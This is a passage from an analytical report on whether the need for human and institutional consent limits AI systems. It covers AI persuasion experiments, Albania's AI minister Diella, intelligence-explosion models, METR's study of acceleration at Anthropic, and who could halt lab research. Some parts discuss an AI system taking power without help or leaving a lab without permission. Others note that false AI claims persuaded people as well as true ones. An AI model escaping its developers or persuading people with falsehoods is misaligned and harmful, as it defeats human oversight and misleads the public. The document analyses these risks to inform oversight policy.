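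It is also mainly about humans who already hold office, and it gives less support to the idea that an AI system could take power without help. An AI system would start without a military command, a palace or a television audience that had reason to obey it. But a ruler who replaced his guards with AI would have nobody left to restrain them if they stopped obeying him.

### Persuading people one at a time

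An AI system that could not command people might still persuade them. The philosopher Hannah Arendt pointed out that persuasion differs from authority because someone who has to argue for an order treats the other person as an equal. Persuasion is also more work, because a manager with authority can give ten instructions in a minute, while a persuader has to make the case for each.

AI systems are now very good at making a case in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system for a median of 14 minutes without being told which it was, and rated it again. The table shows how far opinion moved compared with a chat about an unrelated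 topic.

| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | The tournament itself | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 8 more hours, with a tool that showed what the AI would have said | 9.7 |
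| AI | Instructions to argue from information | About 13 |

The AI systems seem to have won mainly by saying more. They averaged 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

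In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI system raised donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers by about 7 pence. At the AI system's rate, raising £10,000 would take about 48,000 conversations. Software could hold that many, but the participants had just received the pound and were being paid to take part, so other people might respond differently.

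When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI systems' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After four and a half months, neither the AI systems nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation.

AI also moved opinion more than standard campaign advertisements did in two survey experiments with 19,145 people, reported in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026). The experiments tested seven models from leading American companies, and the result is for the models as a group.

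### A prediction about persuasion

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", especially teams of them using simple automated tools, at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They repeated the prediction that September in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. The new experiments test only parts of it.

| Part of the prediction | What Hackenburg and colleagues tested |
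|---|---|
| Trained humans | Champion debaters and professional canvassers, who did worse than AI |
| Teams with simple tools | Individuals, some of whom practised with an AI tool but could not use it during the conversation |
| Getting people to act | Donations of up to £1 |
| Against their own interest | Giving a little money to a well-known charity, which has a cost but which many donors are glad to do |

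The results are strong evidence against the broader idea that skilled humans are already close to the limit of persuasion. They do not refute the prediction itself, because nobody in these experiments gave up savings, broke a law or betrayed an employer. An AI system without a principal might need someone to do one of those things, and a person asked to take that kind of risk has a strong reason to consult a friend first.

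Outside an experiment, people may also decline the conversation altogether, since they can close the window. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most experiments on AI persuasion give participants no choice about exposure and ignore whether people regard such outreach as legitimate.

Two older studies with robots come closer to testing obedience. In 2013 Derek Cormier and colleagues at the University of Manitoba had 27 people rename computer files by hand, a deliberately tedious job. When participants wanted to stop, either a human or a small robot urged them to continue. With the human in charge, 86% kept going to the end, compared with 46% with the robot in charge. In 2016 researchers at Georgia Tech set off a fake fire alarm, and all 26 participants followed a robot guide, although half of them had just watched it lose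 its way. In both studies a university had put the robot in charge, so people were probably responding partly to the university's authority.

### AI officials

Governments can lend an AI system the authority of a public office. In 2020, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich tested how Germans would react to this in an online experiment with 572 people about the European Union. Respondents tended to regard an AI system that made decisions alone as illegitimate. When politicians and an AI system decided together, respondents judged the process and its results about as legitimate as when politicians decided alone.

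Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found a similar gap in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022). Participants thought proceedings were less fair before an AI judge than before a human one. The gap narrowed when the AI judge gave people a hearing and explained its decisions in terms they could follow. This fits Tyler's finding about fair treatment and suggests that some of the objection is to how an AI official behaves rather than to the fact that it is an AI. However, all of these participants were judging imaginary cases and had nothing to lose.

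Albania's government launched a chatbot called Diella in January 2025, and that September Prime Minister Edi Rama named it a cabinet minister to oversee public procurement. Rama promised tenders that would be "100 percent free from corruption", the Tirana Times reported. But the presidential decree that appointed Rama also made him directly responsible for Diella, so a human still held the institutional standing.

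Diella's speech, shown on screens in parliament, included the line "I may not be human, but I am constitutional", according to the German broadcaster DW. In Weber's terms, this was an appeal to legal authority. Opposition members rejected it and banged on their desks until the speaker ended the session after 25 minutes. They then boycotted the vote on the government's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber (Fortune, 2025). Many of them disputed the election, so their reaction is poor evidence of how Albanians would feel about an AI official in a government they trusted.

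Rama said that the competent commission would continue to make the final decision on tenders, using information from Diella, in a speech marking the thirtieth anniversary of the country's procurement system, which the Albanian Government published. He also promised that anyone could review each step by hand. A commission that gets its facts from one source may come to approve whatever that source recommends, but it keeps the legal power to refuse.

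The people behind Diella have since damaged its image more than the software has. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at AKSHI, the agency that developed it, of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors have charged the director and deputy director but had not indicted anyone by mid-August, and that Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders. The Spanish news agency EFE focused on the irony in its report on Diella's first year in office, published in ABC Color as *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). Anila Bisha, the actor, has sued the government for using her likeness without permission. She told DW that she had sometimes worried about what her digital double would say.

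Diella's practical role is still taking shape. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, had planned to bring AI into procurement by autumn of the following year, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*. In October 2026 she said that its use would begin that autumn, according to Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi”, Ibrahimaj* (2026). On November 17 the government had Diella present a new system of centralised purchasing, which it advertised as less bureaucratic and more transparent, as Kalemi's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026) reports. Rama announced a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, to work alongside Diella, according to 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026).

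### Public attitudes in 2026

Americans are wary of AI in general. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data compared five surveys in November and found more negative than positive views in every one.

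People ask AI systems what to do even when they are wary of them. In the same AP-NORC poll, 21% of adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue before the midterm elections. A voter can take a chatbot's advice without believing that AI has any right to govern her, because she is still making her own choice.

People would probably resist an AI official less in some countries than in others. Ipsos's 2026 survey of 32 countries found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. But excitement about a technology is only loosely related to willingness to obey it. To measure that willingness, a government would have to ask about a particular decision, such as a refused building permit, and about who would hear the appeal.

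## Whether these limits slow AI capability or only its effects

An AI system needs the cooperation of people outside the company that built it to run a café, renew a prescription or win over a voter, but it might not need their cooperation to become more capable. If it needs new institutional standing only to act in the outside world, it could become superhuman while landlords, banks and medical boards still held up much of what it tried to do. If it also needs new standing to improve, such institutions could slow its improvement too.

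### What AI research needs from outsiders

The table assumes a large American developer that already has staff, money and access to data centres.

| Input | Whose consent it needs to carry on | Whose consent it needs to expand |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Nobody's | Nobody's |
| Code | Nobody's | Nobody's |
| Experiments | Nobody's, while they fit on its current chips | Whoever supplies more chips |
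| Chips | The cloud company, if it rents them | A chipmaker or cloud company, and sometimes an export authority |
| Electricity | The power company, under an existing contract | The power company, and often a local council and an air-quality regulator |
| Data | Nobody's, for data it lawfully holds or generates itself | Publishers, website owners and paid experts |
| Capital | Nobody's, while its cash lasts | Investors and lenders |
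| Staff | Its employees, who can resign | New recruits |

An AI system working inside the company can therefore improve algorithms and code without asking any outsider. For most of the other inputs, the company needs outside consent only when it wants more of them.

Data is a mixed case. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, much of it from the internet. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Developers have sometimes taken data without permission. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement required it to destroy the files but not any model, so the authors' lack of consent cost the company money without setting its models back.

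For mathematics and coding, developers can also improve a model without involving outsiders, by having it attempt many problems, checking the answers with software, and training it on what worked. In biology the check may be a laboratory experiment, and Waymo's cars could not learn from driverless trips on California roads until the state allowed those trips. Whether a system needs outside consent to improve therefore depends partly on what it is learning to do.

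### Building and deploying

In their AI as Normal Technology guide, Narayanan and Kapoor refer to external bottlenecks to both "building and deploying" powerful AI systems, but they give much more detail about deploying. On building, they said in September 2025 that AI researchers were nowhere close to self-improving systems and had more basic problems to solve than the pair had realised. This claim is about the difficulty of the research rather than anyone's consent. Their forecast of slow economic change does not depend on this claim, because they expect impacts to be gradual "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly".

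Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, distinguished AI's capability from its effects in a 2024 essay quoted in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2025). He conceded that regulation could easily slow the use of AI in medicine and law. But he wrote that "once models can automate AI research itself, that's enough", because the automated researchers could then solve the remaining problems.

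Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth developed this idea into the theory of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software on existing hardware. The main obstacle is that good ideas get harder to find. Researchers use a number, *r*, to represent the returns to research effort. Progress slows if *r* is below 1, continues at a steady rate if it is exactly 1, and accelerates if it is above 1.

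Chan and colleagues report central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed at those levels after full automation, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half, provided nothing else slowed it down.

Few forecasters are that confident. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, put the chance of more than three years of progress in less than one year at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten years at about 20%. Forecasters in a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) were more doubtful. They gave an 18% chance that AI would make six years' worth of progress in two years, even in scenarios where AI systems beat human researchers at month-long projects.

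### Processes that partly wait

A simple formula, which computer engineers know as Amdahl's law, gives the effect of a wait that AI cannot shorten. Let *s* be the share of a project's time that goes on waiting for outsiders, and let AI do everything else *k* times faster. The project then takes *s* + (1 − *s*)/*k* of its original time, so

speed-up = 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*).

| Share of time spent waiting | Speed-up if *k* = 10 | Speed-up if *k* = 100 | Limit, however fast the rest becomes |
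|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 times | 50 times | 100 times |
| 10% | 5 times | 9 times | 10 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 1.2 times | 1.25 times | 1.25 times |

Drug development is near the bottom of the table. The trade group BIO found that a successful drug took an average of 10.5 years from the start of human trials to US approval in 2011–2020. The three phases of trials took 2.3, 3.6 and 3.3 years, and the application and review took 1.3. If the laboratory work beforehand takes roughly four years, the whole process takes 14.5 years, 72% of it after the laboratory stage. If AI did the laboratory work 100 times faster, the whole process would still take more than ten years, making it about 1.4 times as fast as before.

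Regulatory review accounts for a small part of this wait. The FDA normally aims to review a new drug within 10 months of accepting the application for filing, or 6 months for a priority drug, and in 2025 it introduced vouchers with a target of one to two months. Even an instant decision would leave more than nine years of trials. Hospitals, ethics boards and patients must all consent to these trials, but much of the time is spent recruiting patients and observing the drug's effects on them.

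The formula also covers only how long one drug takes, not how many succeed. BIO found that about 8% of drugs entering human trials eventually won approval. If AI chose candidates well enough to double that rate, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines, even if no regulator moved any faster.

Algorithm research is near the top of the table. A researcher thinks of a change, writes the code, runs an experiment and reads the result, all inside the company. If only 1% of the time depended on outsiders, speeding up the rest a hundredfold would make the whole process about 50 times faster.

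But the company's own machines can cause delays too. Suppose a research cycle takes ten days, with six spent thinking and coding and four running the experiment. If AI does the first part 100 times faster, the cycle still takes just over four days, so it is only about 2.5 times faster overall. The company can shorten it further by designing smaller experiments, which it can do without outsiders, or by getting more chips, which requires a contract. Outsiders' power over AI research therefore depends heavily on which of these works better.

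### Proofs and prizes

Pure mathematics involves even less waiting than algorithm research. An OpenAI model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow, as gw (2026) mentions in *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. The model needed no licence, clinical trial or building permit, and mathematicians can build on such a result as soon as they have checked it.

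Official recognition is much slower. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, but it will consider a solution only after it has been published in a suitable outlet, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians have generally accepted it. Many journals also follow guidance from the Committee on Publication Ethics that an AI tool cannot be an author, because it cannot take responsibility for the work, so a human has to put their name to the paper. An AI system's prescription also needs a doctor's name before a pharmacist will hand over the drug, but a theorem is just as useful without a named author.

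### Researchers or chips

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts a shortage of computing power among the strongest objections to the theory. Automated researchers might have thousands of good ideas but too little computing power to test them.

How serious this is depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, extra researchers can largely make up for a lack of chips, for instance by designing better experiments, but if it is below 1, they are soon left waiting for chips to become free. The table shows the effect of a hundredfold increase in research labour with no new chips, calculated with the standard formula and assuming that labour and chips are equally important at the start.

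| σ | Increase in total research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times |
| 1 | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0 | None |

The first and last rows correspond to two estimates from the same data. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between researchers and chips from 2014 to 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the labs bought far more chips per researcher, which at face value gives a σ of 2.58. But models also grew, so an experiment close to the size of the best current model became more expensive, even relative to salaries. The labs kept paying for such experiments, which suggests that researchers achieve little without them. Counting experiments of that size instead of raw computing power gives a σ of about zero.

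If σ is below 1, a software-only explosion is possible in their model only if ideas become easier to find as algorithms improve, and so quickly that human researchers could have started an explosion without AI. They consider this implausible. The data are too limited to show which estimate is right, because there are only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every lab used a third as much computing power for research as for training in every year.

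In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate how much AI systems already contribute to AI research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests. In their model, progress sustains its own acceleration if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has added 9% since the launch of coding agents, though they think this figure has been rising.

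That estimate leaves out research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts at this skill and argues that better taste yields more progress per unit of experimental computing power. In its model, which includes taste, algorithmic progress can sustain itself if the return to researcher quality exceeds about 0.21. Existing estimates of that return range from 0.15 to 0.3, with more of the range above the threshold than below it.

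Some ideas may yield large gains only on larger machines. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a hypothetical method that multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a small training run and by 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. A lab with a fixed number of chips would never get the larger benefit. He expects the effect on current estimates to be small, because labs probably measure their progress every few months, and their machines do not grow much in that time.

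At least one small lab has used better methods to replace a great deal of hardware. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports matching the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, with about one-fiftieth of the computation, for about $500,000. Results like this reduce the standing a developer needs, because far more organisations can raise $500,000 than can sign a contract for a data centre. Magic still had to rent the chips, and a base model needs further training before it is much use as an agent.

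### Acceleration at Anthropic

The best evidence of what happens inside a lab comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff studied Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026 and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Chan and colleagues report that, by Anthropic's own figures, the share of research and development work its AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August.

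Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, calculates what a doubling implies in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026):

1. A model's capability depends on its algorithms and on the computing power used to train it. If the growth of computing power did not speed up, algorithms must have improved about two to three times as fast as before.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If these are equally important and σ is 1, research labour must have risen by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times.
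3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the necessary increase might be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times. If Cotra is right, a tenfold increase in labour has only doubled the pace of progress. Limited computing power and harder problems would then have offset much of the extra labour without stopping the acceleration.

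The estimate warrants caution. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes other labs' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

The blogger nostalgebraist also offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Coding agents were too weak to have caused the speedup. Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 looks similar, so Anthropic may have adopted the same technique later.

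Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reasonably concludes that the doubling is evidence against the extreme view that extra research labour barely helps unless computing power also grows faster. The doubling does not test the more moderate view that a chip shortage will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Anthropic also did not have a fixed supply of chips, because outsiders kept providing more throughout.

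### OpenAI's pretraining record

Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing major results in mathematics. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

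The sudden improvement may have an explanation other than the work of AI researchers. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. The commenter gw suggests that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. It could also have used chips that had accumulated. If so, part of the improvement came from hardware that outsiders had already supplied.

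More general measures of capability have not sped up in the same way. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers. OpenAI's record is therefore strong evidence that capability can grow very quickly while prescribing rules and company law hardly change, but weak evidence that it can grow that quickly without more chips.

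### New data centres

Getting more chips requires institutional standing. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a securities filing of November 2, 2026, Fortune reported. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. Anthropic can meet them only if its sales grow enormously or investors continue to trust it. Few companies could have persuaded suppliers to agree to such contracts.

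Data centre developers can often raise money faster than they can get electricity. In 2024 Dominion Energy, which supplies the world's largest cluster of data centres in northern Virginia, warned that large new sites might wait up to seven years for a connection. Developers have looked for ways to avoid such waits. Elon Musk's company xAI opened its first Memphis data centre in 2024 after 122 days of work, partly by bringing in gas turbines. The company argued that temporary turbines needed no air permit, which local campaigners disputed. In July 2025 the county health department granted a permit for 15 of the turbines.

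A refusal does not always end a project either. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of a large proposed data centre, which would have used city water. The developer kept the site, outside the city limits, and changed the cooling design to use less water.

These cases suggest that a wealthy developer can shorten a wait or take a different route, but still has to build something large in one place, where neighbours and officials can see it. Chan and colleagues note that hardware improvements typically take years of manufacturing and construction, while a lab can use better software almost immediately. If AI research came to depend mostly on new data centres, its pace would depend on councils and power companies, much as the pace of drug development depends on clinical trials.

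### Who could still refuse

The leading labs already hold the standing that current AI research requires. When an AI agent at Anthropic starts an experiment, it uses chips, electricity and data that the company has already arranged, under authority the company has delegated to it. No landlord or bank has to approve the experiment. An AI system that left the lab without permission would lose all this and have to find its own computing power.

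Outsiders could still withdraw some of what the labs rely on.

| Who | What they could withhold | How soon research would slow |
|---|---|---|
| A chipmaker, or a government that controls exports | New chips | Over months or years, because installed chips keep working |
| A cloud company that owns the machines | Chips already in use | At once, though it might breach a contract |
| A power company | New connections | Over years |
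| Investors and lenders | Money to expand | When the lab's cash runs short |
| A court or government with the legal power | Permission to continue particular work | As soon as the lab obeys the order |

The last of these would need evidence to justify acting, and most of that evidence is inside the labs. Chan and colleagues warn that a company could automate much of its research without outsiders noticing, because it uses its newest systems internally first and current reporting rules do not adequately cover that use. They want governments to require more reporting and to work out with data-centre operators how to pause specific AI research.

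Labs could also agree to stop at common limits. Pachocki proposes basing these limits partly on pretraining loss, with labs not passing each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. By the waiting formula, even short stops would greatly reduce the speed-up when labs work very fast. If a lab that used to need six months for each new generation of models now works 100 times faster, a generation takes less than two days. An 18-day review after each generation would cut the speed-up from 100 times to about 9.

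Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. A lab could therefore stay within a limit on loss and still make its models much more capable.
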